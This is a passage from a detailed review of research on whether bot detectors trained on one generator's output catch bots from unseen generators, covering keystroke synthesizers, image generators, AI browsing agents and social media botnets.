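The 0.99 therefore applies to two closely related synthesizers that one laboratory fitted to the same typists. The human samples all come from a single dataset of sentences typed quickly from memory, which is not how people fill in a form or write a message. None of the bots came from software in real use. The researchers note that most bots are not built to type realistically. A detector might catch those easily, but this experiment can't confirm it.

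### Twelve synthesizers

Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, ran a much larger cross-test, focused on USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. They started from González's (2022) *Dataset of Human-written and Synthesized Samples of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, which combines human typing from three public sources with synthetic versions of the same texts and gave them 18,816 human sessions. The detectors received only hold times and inter-key times, partly to protect privacy, since the keys would reveal what people wrote.

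The twelve synthesizers differ in how much of human typing they preserve:

- Three draw hold times and gaps independently, with equal probability across a wide human range. They differ only in the algorithm that produces the random numbers.
- Two reuse real pairs of a hold time and a gap, drawn from everyone's data. One of them also takes the previous pair into account.
- Five come from González's dataset and choose timings to suit the preceding keys, using data from the person they imitate.
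- Two are GANs that produce whole stretches of timings at once.

With 70 keystrokes per sample, a random forest had a closed-set AUC above 0.9 for every synthesizer. Performance dropped markedly on unseen synthesizers, and Lotto and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mostly learned quirks of individual synthesizers. Detectors did transfer well between synthesizers that work the same way. Transfer was almost perfect among the three simple random synthesizers, as expected, since changing the random-number algorithm should make no visible difference to the typing. This is a good reason not to judge an open-set test by the number of generators alone.

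Transfer between groups again depended on which group was used for training and which for testing. Detectors trained on the context-based synthesizers caught the simple random bots but did much worse on bots from the two synthesizers that reuse real pairs. Detectors trained on the simpler groups mostly failed to catch the context-based bots. The two context-based synthesizers that sample from histograms of human timings were the most useful for training. Forests trained on them had AUCs above 0.9 even against the GANs, while forests trained on the GANs did not reliably catch simpler bots.

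Lotto and colleagues found no rule that more sophisticated bots make better training data. DeAlcala and colleagues' 2023 results might suggest such a rule, because detectors trained on their neural synthesizer transferred better than those trained on their simpler one. But GANs may produce realistic typing of only one sort, so a detector trained on it may miss bots with cruder flaws.

The groups are consistent with the idea that detectors transfer between synthesizers with shared flaws. A detector trained on either of the two synthesizers that reuse real pairs also recognises the other. Both take those pairs from many people, so each pair is realistic but the sequence mixes typists. A detector trained on a bot whose individual timings look wrong could succeed without learning to detect that mixing.

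The study has three limits. Lotto and colleagues held out synthesizers but never a real injection tool, because they made their bot samples by replacing the timings in human sessions, not by recording a USB device. They split the data by session, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. They also report transfer as AUC, not as the share of bots caught at a fixed threshold.

### Weaker training bots and stronger test bots

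Two other studies from 2026 tested detectors trained on fairly crude bots. Condrey found that five classifiers perfectly separated people from a bot with a fast, unnaturally even rhythm, but labelled at least 99.8% of samples from three unseen generators as human. The perfect closed-set score was easy to achieve because the bot's rhythm varied much less than any human's.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) used the same human typing data as DeAlcala and colleagues. Its detectors trained on rule-based imitators had an AUC of 0.500 against a learned generator absent from their training data. Even a detector trained on that generator reached only 0.681, so poor transfer explains just part of the failure.

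None of the three 2026 studies reports an open-set test of a detector that processes keystrokes in order, as the LSTM does. Lotto and colleagues trained such networks but used the random forest for their cross-test, and the other two studies used summary statistics of each typing sample. It is still unknown whether the LSTM's near-perfect transfer would hold for a synthesizer that keeps a steady personal speed.

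## Why does a detector miss bots from an unseen generator?

A classifier trained on humans and one generator's bots finds a boundary between those two groups. It doesn't need a general description of human behaviour to do this, so bots from another generator can fall on either side of the boundary. This can explain why transfer in the swipe and typing experiments ranged from near-total failure to near-perfect, and why it worked much better in one direction than in the other for several pairs of generators.

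### An example with two features

Suppose a detector measures two features of each sample. In humans, the features vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three generators make bots with the same spread as humans but different averages: (3, 0) for generator A, (0, 3) for B and (3, 3) for C. If the first feature measured how straight a swipe is and the second how even its timing is, A's swipes would be too straight, B's too evenly timed, and C's both.

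On equal numbers of humans and A's bots, the most accurate detector ignores the second feature and flags every sample whose first feature is above 1.5, halfway between the two groups' averages. It wrongly flags about 6.7% of humans and misses about 6.7% of A's bots, so its accuracy is 93.3%. B's bots have the same distribution as humans on the first feature, so the detector flags only 6.7% of them and its accuracy is 50%. C's bots have the same distribution as A's on that feature, so the accuracy is 93.3% again.

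The best detector for C adds the two features and flags any sample whose sum is above 3. Its accuracy on C is 98.3%, because two flaws separate the groups more widely than one does. But A's bots have an average sum of 3, so the detector catches only half of them, and its accuracy on A is 74.2%.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.3% | 50.0% | 93.3% |
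| B | 50.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| C | 74.2% | 74.2% | 98.3% |

A's bots have one flaw, and C's bots have that flaw plus a second, so a detector trained on A works better on C than a detector trained on C works on A. C's detector is 19 points less accurate on A than A's own detector. More than half of that loss comes from the threshold, and lowering it from 3 to 1.5 would raise the accuracy to 85.6%. The rest comes from the second feature, which adds only noise when the bots come from A. No threshold on the first feature would help A's detector catch B's bots, because that feature carries no information about them. This difference shows in the AUC, which is 0.93 for C's detector on A and 0.50 for A's detector on B.

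Asymmetry also arises when two generators have the same flaw to different degrees. If a cruder generator's bots average (6, 0), A's detector catches practically all of them, and its accuracy is 96.7%, higher than on A itself. The best detector for the cruder bots has its threshold at 3, so it catches only half of A's bots. The neural and universal typing bots may differ in the same way, with the universal ones being cruder.

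Acien and colleagues found higher accuracy on unfamiliar bots. As a detector, they used the discriminator from their swipe GAN, trained only on human and GAN swipes. All eight versions they tried were more accurate on handcrafted swipes than on GAN swipes (86.8% against 77.8% for the largest touch-only version). One likely reason is that only the GAN swipes had been adjusted during training to get past the discriminator.

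### Why more training data can make transfer worse

With few training samples, a classifier can only estimate the boundary roughly. Suppose that A's detector still has a straight boundary through the point halfway between humans and A's bots, but a small sample has tilted it by 30 degrees. A tilt towards catching B makes high values of the second feature count as a sign of a bot. The opposite tilt makes them count as a sign of a human. If both tilts are equally likely, the accuracies are:

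| Boundary | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93.3% | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Tilted towards catching B | 90.3% | 74.1% | 95.0% |
| Tilted away from catching B | 90.3% | 45.3% | 66.2% |
| Average of the two tilts | 90.3% | 59.7% | 80.6% |

On average, the rough boundaries do better on B than the exact one. The exact boundary catches so few of B's bots that tilting it the wrong way loses few detections, while tilting it the right way can add many. The rough boundaries do worse on C, where the exact boundary already catches most of the bots. More data from A would therefore lower the average accuracy on B and raise it on C. The typing forests showed both trends, one in each direction of transfer. Random forests don't use straight-line boundaries, so the example shows only that such trends are possible, not that tilted boundaries caused them.

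The two tilted detectors also have identical closed-set scores but differ by 29 points on B. Classifiers with equal closed-set scores can differ in the same way because algorithms choose differently among boundaries that fit the training data about equally well.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a neural network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could learn to tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. New pictures with the same layout can't reveal which rule it has learned, because all three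 give the right answers. When the researchers changed the layout, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been relying on position.

Closed-set tests of bot detectors have the same limitation. If one detector for generator C uses only the first feature and another uses only the second, both have an accuracy of 93.3% on C. On generator A, the first detector's accuracy is still 93.3%, but the second's is 50%.

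Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts partly to discriminative learning, in which a model learns only to tell classes apart. Any feature that reliably separates the training data is enough, even if it is a small part of what distinguishes the classes in general. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, since a shortcut works just as well on more samples of the same kind. The model's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons.

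A shortcut can be a valid sign of a bot, since real AI agents also swipe in straight lines. But a detector may learn only that shortcut and then miss bots that lack it.

Some evidence from text suggests that different models learn different shortcuts from the same data. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, and tested whether differences in them between the training and test texts correlated with accuracy on unseen language models. Past-tense use had the strongest correlation for detectors built on the pretrained model DeBERTa (0.42), while the pronoun "it" had the strongest for those built on RoBERTa (0.39). Each of these features accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in accuracy, and a correlation can't establish that the detectors used them.

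### When "human" becomes the default answer

A's detector tests only for A's flaw, so it labels as human every sample below 1.5 on the first feature, including samples that no human would produce. A bot below that threshold would pass even with a value of 50 on the second feature. Nearly all bots from a generator with averages of (−3, 0) would also pass, though their swipes would be much too crooked rather than too straight like A's.

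Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, found the same behaviour in image detectors. They studied a neural network trained on 720,000 images, half real and half made by ProGAN, a GAN. They tested it on images from other GANs and from newer kinds of generator, including diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps.

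| Test generator | Kind | Real images labelled correctly | Generated images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (open-source version) | Autoregressive | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On the last three generators, the network labelled almost everything as real. Ojha and colleagues call "real" a "sink class", meaning it takes in any image that lacks the pattern the network learned to detect. When they plotted the network's internal features, ProGAN's images formed one cluster, while images from a diffusion model and two sets of real photographs fell together in another.

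The researchers attribute the misses to a repeating pattern that GANs leave in the fine detail of their images. They found it in images from two other GANs but not in images from diffusion models or in real photographs. A network that detects this pattern can already separate its training classes, so further training does little to teach it about real images. A bad threshold was only part of the problem, because accuracy on LDM's images rose only from 51.3% to 63.2% even when the researchers chose the best threshold for each test set.

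*Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how this imbalance develops during training. The detector learned to recognise its training fakes, which were manipulated faces, within a few steps. At that point its loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, was about 100 times larger on real images than on fakes. The researchers think this happens because the fakes come from a few methods and resemble one another, while real images vary much more. The same is probably true of behavioural data, where hundreds of people supply the human samples and one program supplies the bots. That would fit the results of the swipe and typing studies, where random forests labelled almost all unfamiliar bots as human when transfer failed.

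Newer image detectors still have this problem. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark built from modern image models, finds that existing detectors are generally much less accurate on fake images than on real ones. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which combines several detectors, also repeatedly reports the sink-class failure.

*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) shows that detectors can also learn signs that an image is real, not just flaws that mark it as fake, and that these signs can be misleading. Some of the real training images for two existing detectors had been compressed with WEBP, while the fakes had not. The detectors learned to associate the compression with real images, so they rated a fake as more real after it was compressed. The effect was much weaker in a detector trained without those images.

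The same paper describes a similar mistake unrelated to compression. A detector trained on images from LDM did poorly on images from FLUX, a newer model. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 real photographs through the part of each model that encodes and rebuilds images, so that the two sets of fakes had the same content. They then added up the features that pushed the detector towards "fake" and, separately, those that pushed it towards "real". The FLUX versions had weaker fake features and often stronger real ones. Rajan and Lee suggest that the detector had learned to treat some fine details as a sign of a real photograph because LDM can't reproduce them, but FLUX can.

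A bot detector could miss some new bots because they lack the training bots' flaw, and others because they have a human trait that the training bots lacked. In the second case, a better imitation of people adds evidence that the bot is human, as well as removing evidence that it is a bot.

### A bound on the error

Learning theory describes transfer in more general terms. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on one distribution of data (the source) and used on another (the target). For every classifier in a chosen class, such as all straight-line boundaries, they prove that

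target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of source samples that the classifier gets wrong. The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that matter to this class of classifiers. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on source samples and how often it disagrees on target samples. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a term to the bound, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

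The bound follows from combining three inequalities that involve the trained classifier h and the best joint classifier h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. Their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

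For a bot detector, the source might be half humans and half A's bots, and the target half humans and half B's bots. If both human halves come from the same population, they cancel out of the divergence and leave only the difference between the two generators:

target error ≤ source error + ½V + λ

Here V is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree about A's bots and how often they disagree about B's. It lies between 0 and 1, so ½V is at most 0.5. If the users and devices also change, the human halves no longer cancel, and the middle term can be as large as 1.

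The bound separates two reasons a detector may fail on a new generator. If λ is large, no classifier in the class works well for both generators, so the detector needs different features or a more flexible model. If λ is small but V is large, a good joint classifier exists, but training on the available data may not find it.

As a prediction, the bound is much less useful. The two-feature example shows why, with straight-line boundaries as the class of classifiers:

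| Transfer | Source error | ½V | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6.7% | 48.3% | 28.9% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| A to C | 6.7% | 43.3% | 11.3% | 61.3% | 6.7% |
| C to A | 1.7% | 43.3% | 11.3% | 56.3% | 25.8% |

All three bounds hold, but none is informative. Even if A's detector missed every bot, its error would be only 53.3%, because it still labels most humans correctly. The bound is higher for A to C than for C to A, although the actual error is much lower for A to C. V and λ are the same in both directions, so the higher bound comes entirely from A's higher source error. The bound can't explain the asymmetry in actual error because it has to cover every classifier in the class, while the asymmetry depends on which classifier the training data produces.

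The terms are also hard to measure with real data. Ben-David and colleagues show how to approximate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source samples from target samples. This still requires samples from the new generator, and estimating λ also requires labels. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that this kind of divergence is generally intractable for neural networks because it requires searching every classifier the network could represent. They calculated four of the more practical bounds for two image tasks under favourable assumptions. In their basic form, all four bounds put the maximum error above 100%. Some bounds became useful after the researchers set aside part of the training data to tighten them.

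Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe the older divergence bounds as "usually vacuous in real world settings". Their alternative bounds the error of only the classifier in use. They train a second classifier to agree with it on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. If no simple classifier can do both, the original is probably still accurate. The method gave informative bounds on many image benchmarks, but it needs unlabelled target samples and an assumption about the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that no method can bound error under distribution shift without assumptions.

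### Flaws that generators share

A detector can still catch bots from an unseen generator, because generators tend to share some flaws. Developers reuse methods, and many generators have trouble imitating the same aspects of human behaviour. In Ojha and colleagues' study, for example, the detector trained on ProGAN caught about 60% of the images from two other GANs. *Fusion Under Component Failure* attributes earlier successes of this kind to upsampling, the step in which a network enlarges a small image, which leaves similar traces in many generators' output. The keystroke LSTM may likewise have detected a flaw that both typing synthesizers shared.

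Newer image models may also share flaws. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a method that uses a single generator to produce images in the regions where a detector is weak. In the detector's feature space, these images overlapped with those from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and FLUX, three generators with different designs, and all of them had similar frequency patterns. BigGAN's images, however, formed their own cluster and had a grid-like frequency pattern that the other unseen generators lacked. In contrast to the overlap among the newer models, *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) found that images from different models formed clearly distinct clusters.

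These findings are compatible, because generators can share one flaw and differ in others. Suppose generator D has averages of (3, −3), so it has the same flaw as C on the first feature and the opposite flaw on the second. A detector that used only the first feature would be 93.3% accurate on both generators. But the best detector for C adds the two features, and D's flaws cancel out in the sum, so that detector catches only 1.7% of D's bots.

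Ojha and colleagues found something similar with images. A network trained in the usual way on LDM's images did poorly at ranking GAN images against real ones, with a mean average precision of 60.2% (100% would be a perfect ranking). They then trained a simple classifier on the same images, using features from a network that had learned to match pictures with captions, and it reached 97.3% on GAN images. LDM and GAN images therefore differ from real photographs in some of the same ways, but the network trained in the usual way on LDM's images had not learned these shared differences.

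## Do detectors trained on simulated bots catch AI agents that browse the web?

Some detectors trained on simulated bots catch AI agents, but others trained on the same data miss many of their sessions. In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich trained four detectors on humans and simulated bots, then tested them on recordings of a real AI agent. One detector caught every session, but the other three each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. Other studies from 2026 report almost perfect detection of AI agents, but they train and test their detectors on the same agents.

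### How an agent uses a browser

An AI browsing agent is a large language model connected to a browser. The model receives the current page, as a screenshot or a description of its structure, and outputs an action such as clicking a button or entering text. The software around the model, often called a harness, passes this action to an automation tool, which carries it out in the browser. The model then receives the updated page and outputs the next action. Many agents use Playwright, an automation tool that programmers also use for ordinary scripted bots.

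A scripted bot follows preset steps, so unlike an agent it never has to wait for a model. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded humans, scripted bots and agents shopping on a test website. The median time between a visit's first and last request to the server was 4.4 seconds for bots, 39.4 for humans and 43.6 for agents. Agents took about as long as humans but paused longer between requests, with a median gap of 3.2 seconds, against 0.6 for humans and 0.4 for bots. Bots tended to repeat the same combination of page events from visit to visit, while humans varied most and agents often fell in between. But when a bot and an agent used the same tool, their connections to the server had identical technical fingerprints, so some of an agent's traces come from the tool and some from the model.

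*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the traces of seven agents in more detail. None moved the mouse continuously between clicks. The browser registered a single movement at the target, followed immediately by the click. When the agents scrolled, the page moved in jumps. Text entry varied more. Some agents pasted the text, one normally filled the field without any keystrokes, and others sent keystrokes about 1 to 10 milliseconds apart, much faster than any person types. The typing detectors described earlier would have no rhythm to analyse when an agent pastes its text.

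### The Munich experiment

Choudhary and colleagues trained their detectors on 5,000 human and bot samples. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs. The bots came from the three-profile generator described earlier. Its "headless" bots produce no mouse, scroll or keyboard events. Its "scripted" bots move in nearly straight lines and click quickly. Its "sophisticated" bots have averages closer to those of humans.

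The test used 1,025 sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, operated the Chrome browser through Playwright. Claude worked on ten tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia pages and dragging objects. The training data contained no agent sessions, so this was an open-set test. Each detector could output only "human" or "bot".

| Detector | Agents passed as human | Average bot score |
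|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 39.1% | 0.633 |
| Tabular transformer | 34.5% | 0.633 |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 0.548 |
| XGBoost | 0.0% | 0.904 |

The neural network is simple, with no special structure. The tabular transformer, SAINT, is a network designed for tables of features. It learns how much weight to give each feature based on the others.

The paper doesn't list these four detectors' catch rates on simulated bots. However, Choudhary and colleagues later retrained two of them, the transformer and the random forest, with agents as a third class, and these versions correctly labelled 98.5% and 99.3% of new simulated bots, respectively. If the original detectors were about as good, their miss rates rose from 1–2% on simulated bots to 30–35% on agents. This increase is large, but much smaller than in the worst swipe and typing tests, where random forests missed over 90% of unfamiliar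 bots.

The random forest's average score of 0.548 is just above the threshold of 0.5. Many agents probably scored close to the threshold, so a small change to it could have greatly changed the share that passed. Choudhary and colleagues point out that a score near 0.5 can mean that the session resembles neither of the classes the detector was trained on, rather than that the agent behaves like a person.

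### Why the detectors disagreed

The simulator's assumptions may partly explain the spread from 0% to 39%. One feature measures how often a click follows a sudden long jump of the cursor. In the simulator, it averages 0.55 for scripted bots and 0.18 for sophisticated ones, compared with 0.05 for humans. In the recorded agent sessions it was exactly 0, on the human side of the boundary, because Playwright did not produce the jumps that the feature counts.

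On other features, the agents resembled bots. They produced very few mouse events, whereas humans in the dataset averaged 15 per second and the two kinds of simulated bot that used a mouse averaged 2 and 8. A detector that relied mainly on cursor jumps would tend to classify an agent as human, while one that relied mainly on the event rate would tend to flag it, even though both could do well on the simulated bots. This explanation fits the earlier finding that classifiers with similar closed-set scores can differ greatly on a new generator, but the experiment did not test it.

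Choudhary and colleagues distrust XGBoost's perfect score because, they say, the model detected the agents through "coincidental" features, such as missing scroll events and missing mouse movement before clicks. They call this kind of detection brittle. XGBoost may have learned to rely on these features from the headless bots, which produce no events of any kind.

This criticism is only partly convincing, because the researchers' own improved detector relies on much the same missing events, which they describe in that case as a structural result of how automation tools work. The better reason for caution is that they ran only one open-set test, with one agent. XGBoost generalised in that test, but the result doesn't show whether the same rule would catch a different agent. The rule might also flag people who read a short page without scrolling or moving the mouse, and the human data contained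 no ordinary browsing that could reveal such false alarms.

The 39.1% and 34.5% depend on the bot simulation, because the detectors were trained on simulated bots. If those bots had made no cursor jumps, for example, the detectors could not have learned to treat jumps as a sign of a bot. The paper also claims that the percentages don't depend on the simulation, since the humans and agents in the comparison were real, but that is true only of the test data. The percentages come from four detectors trained on one simulator and tested on one agent, and another simulator could have produced quite different ones.

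### Adding a third class

Choudhary and colleagues blame the misses on the choice of labels. A detector that can answer only "human" or "bot" has no correct place for an agent, they argue, so they added a third label, "agent". They trained new detectors on equal numbers of humans, simulated bots and agents, and measured performance on each class with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the catch rate):

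F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In all 30 runs, the detectors labelled every test agent correctly and never labelled a human or a simulated bot as an agent, giving an agent F1 of 1.000. The runs covered three types of classifier and ten random splits of the data.

However, this experiment both gave the detectors a new label and trained them on agents for the first time. Training on agents may well be enough to close the gap. In a footnote, Choudhary and colleagues accept that a two-label detector would also flag agents if its training data included agents labelled as bots. With a third label, though, a website can treat agents differently from other bots, for instance by letting an agent buy a train ticket for a customer while blocking a scraper.

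The perfect score is also a closed-set result. The training and test agents were both Claude, operating the same browser through the same tool on the same ten tasks. Each task had about 100 sessions on average, so a random split almost guarantees that the training data includes sessions very similar to each test session. The test sets were also fairly small, with about 154 agents each. The researchers calculate that zero errors in a set of that size is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.4%.

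Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to pause while the model computes and then act in a burst. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, but removing all four did not lower the catch rate. Two other features, the rate of mouse events and the variation in click duration, were enough to identify every agent without mislabelling anyone else as an agent. The researchers conclude that their method detects the automation tool, not the model's reasoning.

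If so, the detectors might transfer to another language model that uses Playwright but fail on an agent that uses a different tool. However, Choudhary and colleagues expect several other tools to leave similar traces because those tools control the browser through the same protocol. The researchers recorded only Playwright, so they call this a testable prediction.

Their search for small feature sets included a detector that used only the straightness of the cursor's path. It caught 100% of the agents, but only because it labelled every session "agent". Its precision was 0.33 because a third of the sessions were agents.

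### People who were solving CAPTCHAs

The human data creates another problem, because people solving these CAPTCHAs used only the mouse. They never typed, scrolled or moved between pages, as the agents did. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by their tasks and appear to have learned the difference between a person and an agent.

Choudhary and colleagues checked for this by removing every feature that depended on typing, scrolling or the time between actions, which left nine measures of mouse behaviour and five yes-or-no facts. In a second check, they also removed the yes-or-no facts. The agent F1 stayed at 1.000 in both checks, for both the transformer and a detector built from boosted decision trees. Separating humans from simulated bots became slightly harder, and the transformer's average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.991 to 0.978.

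This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the detectors only checked whether somebody had typed or scrolled. But mouse behaviour also depends on the task. Someone solving a visual puzzle has to keep moving the mouse, while someone reading a Wikipedia article may not touch it for a minute. Both checks left the rate of mouse events in the data, and it was one of the two features that were enough to identify the agents.

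The two groups' data also came from different recording systems. The researchers reconstructed clicks and timings from the cursor positions and button states in the CAPTCHA dataset, but recorded the agents' browser events directly. Removing the typing and scrolling features does not remove this difference. Choudhary and colleagues recommend that future studies record people doing the same tasks as the agents.

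### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent*, which appeared two months earlier, had already done this. Wang and colleagues built a website where agents and people booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post. They tested five commercial agents (ChatGPT Agent, ChatGPT's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent completed 1,000 runs, and 56 undergraduates completed 546 in total.

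An XGBoost classifier labelled each run as human or as one of the seven agents. Its inputs were 50 measures of behaviour and 418 facts about the browser and computer, such as screen size, installed fonts and the number of processor cores. With a random split into training and test runs, the average F1 was 0.822 from the browser and computer facts alone, 0.999 from behaviour alone and 1.000 from both.

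Behaviour was more informative than browser fingerprints because agents running on the same computer had identical fingerprints. A lack of continuous mouse movement was one of the clearest signs that a visitor was not human. This agrees with the Munich result, and the evidence is stronger because it covers seven products and includes people doing the same tasks.

Wang and colleagues then tested how much the classifier depended on the task. They trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, holding out each task in turn.

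| Test | F1 from behaviour | F1 from behaviour and browser facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all tasks | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| New task: forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| New task: shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| New task: flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |

Classifiers that used only behaviour became much less reliable on an unfamiliar task. The researchers had expected a drop because the tasks call for different actions. Booking a flight involves filling in many short form fields, while posting on a forum involves writing one long text. If a classifier is trained on two of the tasks, its training data may not include the kind of form filling that the third requires.

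These scores don't show how many agents would have passed as human. The F1 is an average over eight classes, so mistaking Comet for Claude lowers it just as mistaking Comet for a person does. If the detector only had to separate people from agents, the drop might have been much smaller, or there might have been hardly any.

Browser facts appear to make the classifier far more robust, but this may be partly because the computers stayed the same. The local agents ran on three lab machines, the cloud-based agents ran on their providers' servers, and the students used their own devices. Each kind of device appeared in both training and testing, even when the task was new, so the classifier could have recognised familiar machines rather than agents. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents might share fingerprints in practice, even though none did in their data. If a student had installed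 a local agent, the two would probably have had very similar fingerprints.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier has no class for an agent outside the seven. It would label a session from an eighth agent as one of those seven or as "human". A website that only wants to flag automation would miss the agent only if the label were "human". The researchers suggest that some differences between people and agents may extend to other products, but they did not test this by holding out an agent. They have published their recordings, so a leave-one-agent-out test would require no new data.

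### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that provides security to many websites. They turned on its two controls for AI bots and asked each agent to do the three tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. The *FP-Agent* classifier detected all seven agents.

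The comparison shows that these free controls do little against browsing agents, but the two detectors were not tested on equal terms. The *FP-Agent* classifier had trained on hundreds of runs from every agent in the test, while Cloudflare's controls target known AI crawlers and assistants. Manus is on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think it was probably blocked because it identified itself. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how well a learned detector transfers to new agents, and it doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

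### What happens when a whole agent is new

Several other groups have reported almost perfect detection in 2026, again with known agents. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a decision tree with network and behavioural data to identify six agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. They did not test the detector on later recordings or on a version of an agent left out of training. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports 99.3% accuracy on a random 80/20 split, using technical fingerprints and no behavioural data.

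Xu and Li ran a harder test, holding out one shopping task at a time and testing on people who were not in the training data. Four classifiers labelled all the human visits correctly, and their average F1 over humans, bots and agents ranged from 0.944 to 1.000. The only errors were between bots and agents. But the test included only 24 human visits, made by four people. Even if all 24 had been independent, a true error rate of about 12% could have produced no errors. Training and testing also used the same bot and agent programs.

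New versions of a product could reduce detection as much as new products do. Several tools in the honeysite study changed noticeably over its four months. Wang and colleagues likewise saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change during their experiment, though most of the other commercial agents stayed stable. If a detector is trained on a product in January, that product may therefore be something like an unseen generator by May.

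In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 language models was operating a browser. In one experiment, they left out each model in turn and measured whether the classifier could recognise its sessions as unknown. This tested open-set recognition, but the data contained no humans, so it did not test whether a bot detector can distinguish unfamiliar agents from people.

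For most of the models, the AUC was above 0.60, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. An agent that is easy to identify when the classifier has trained on it can still be hard to detect when it is new. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify after training, with an F1 of up to 96%, but when it was left out of training, the AUC fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, and as low as 0.38. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tended to score Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions as more familiar than those of the models it had trained on.

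In the same study, a classifier trained to identify models in one harness performed close to chance on the same models in another. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the average F1 back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. Telling models apart is a finer task than telling agents from people, so a bot detector might be less affected by a change of harness. Still, the result shows that an agent's behaviour depends on the combination of model and harness, so a test that holds out only one of them covers just part of what could be new about an agent.

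The closest study to the missing experiment is *Agent or Human?* (2026), which tests whether a detector can tell code changes made by AI coding agents from those made by people. Its detectors reached an AUC of up to 0.859 in the main test. When the training data left out one of the two most common agents, the AUC for that agent was only 0.702 or 0.706. The detectors had learned some traits that agents share, but much of their performance came from the habits of particular products. Code changes contain no mouse movements or browser events, though, so we can't predict from these figures how a web detector would do.

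## Do social media bot detectors recognise bots from a new botnet?

Some do, but a detector can miss nearly every account in a new botnet. In a 2018 test on Twitter, the catch rate for kinds of bot absent from training averaged 57.5% and ranged from 0.7% to 98.1%. Detectors also do much worse when tested on a labelled dataset other than the one they were trained on, though part of that drop comes from how researchers collected and labelled the accounts. Results from 2026 on accounts run by language models are just as uneven.

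### What counts as a sample and a generator

In this field, each sample is a whole account. A detector may receive an account's profile data (such as its age and number of followers), measures of its posting (such as how many links it shares and how similar its posts are), and sometimes the network of accounts it follows. A botnet, the generator here, is a group of accounts that one operator controls.

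Researchers rarely see the software that runs a botnet. They find bots by tracing a spam campaign, buying fake followers from a vendor or asking people to judge profiles. A dataset may therefore contain one botnet, several, or an unsorted mixture, and the bots in a new dataset do not always come from a new generator.

### Leaving out one botnet at a time

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) gathered more than 1.5 million bots in over 20 classes for *LOBO*. Three classes supplied most of them: 357,000 "Star Wars bots" that posted only quotations from Star Wars novels, 500,000 "Bursty bots" that posted a few links just after creation and then stopped, and 700,000 accounts that an earlier detector, DeBot, had flagged for synchronised posting. The smaller classes included purchased fake followers, spammers and accounts that attacked two journalists. To collect human accounts, the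 researchers started from one real user and traced whom each person followed, up to four steps away, on the assumption that real people seldom follow bots.

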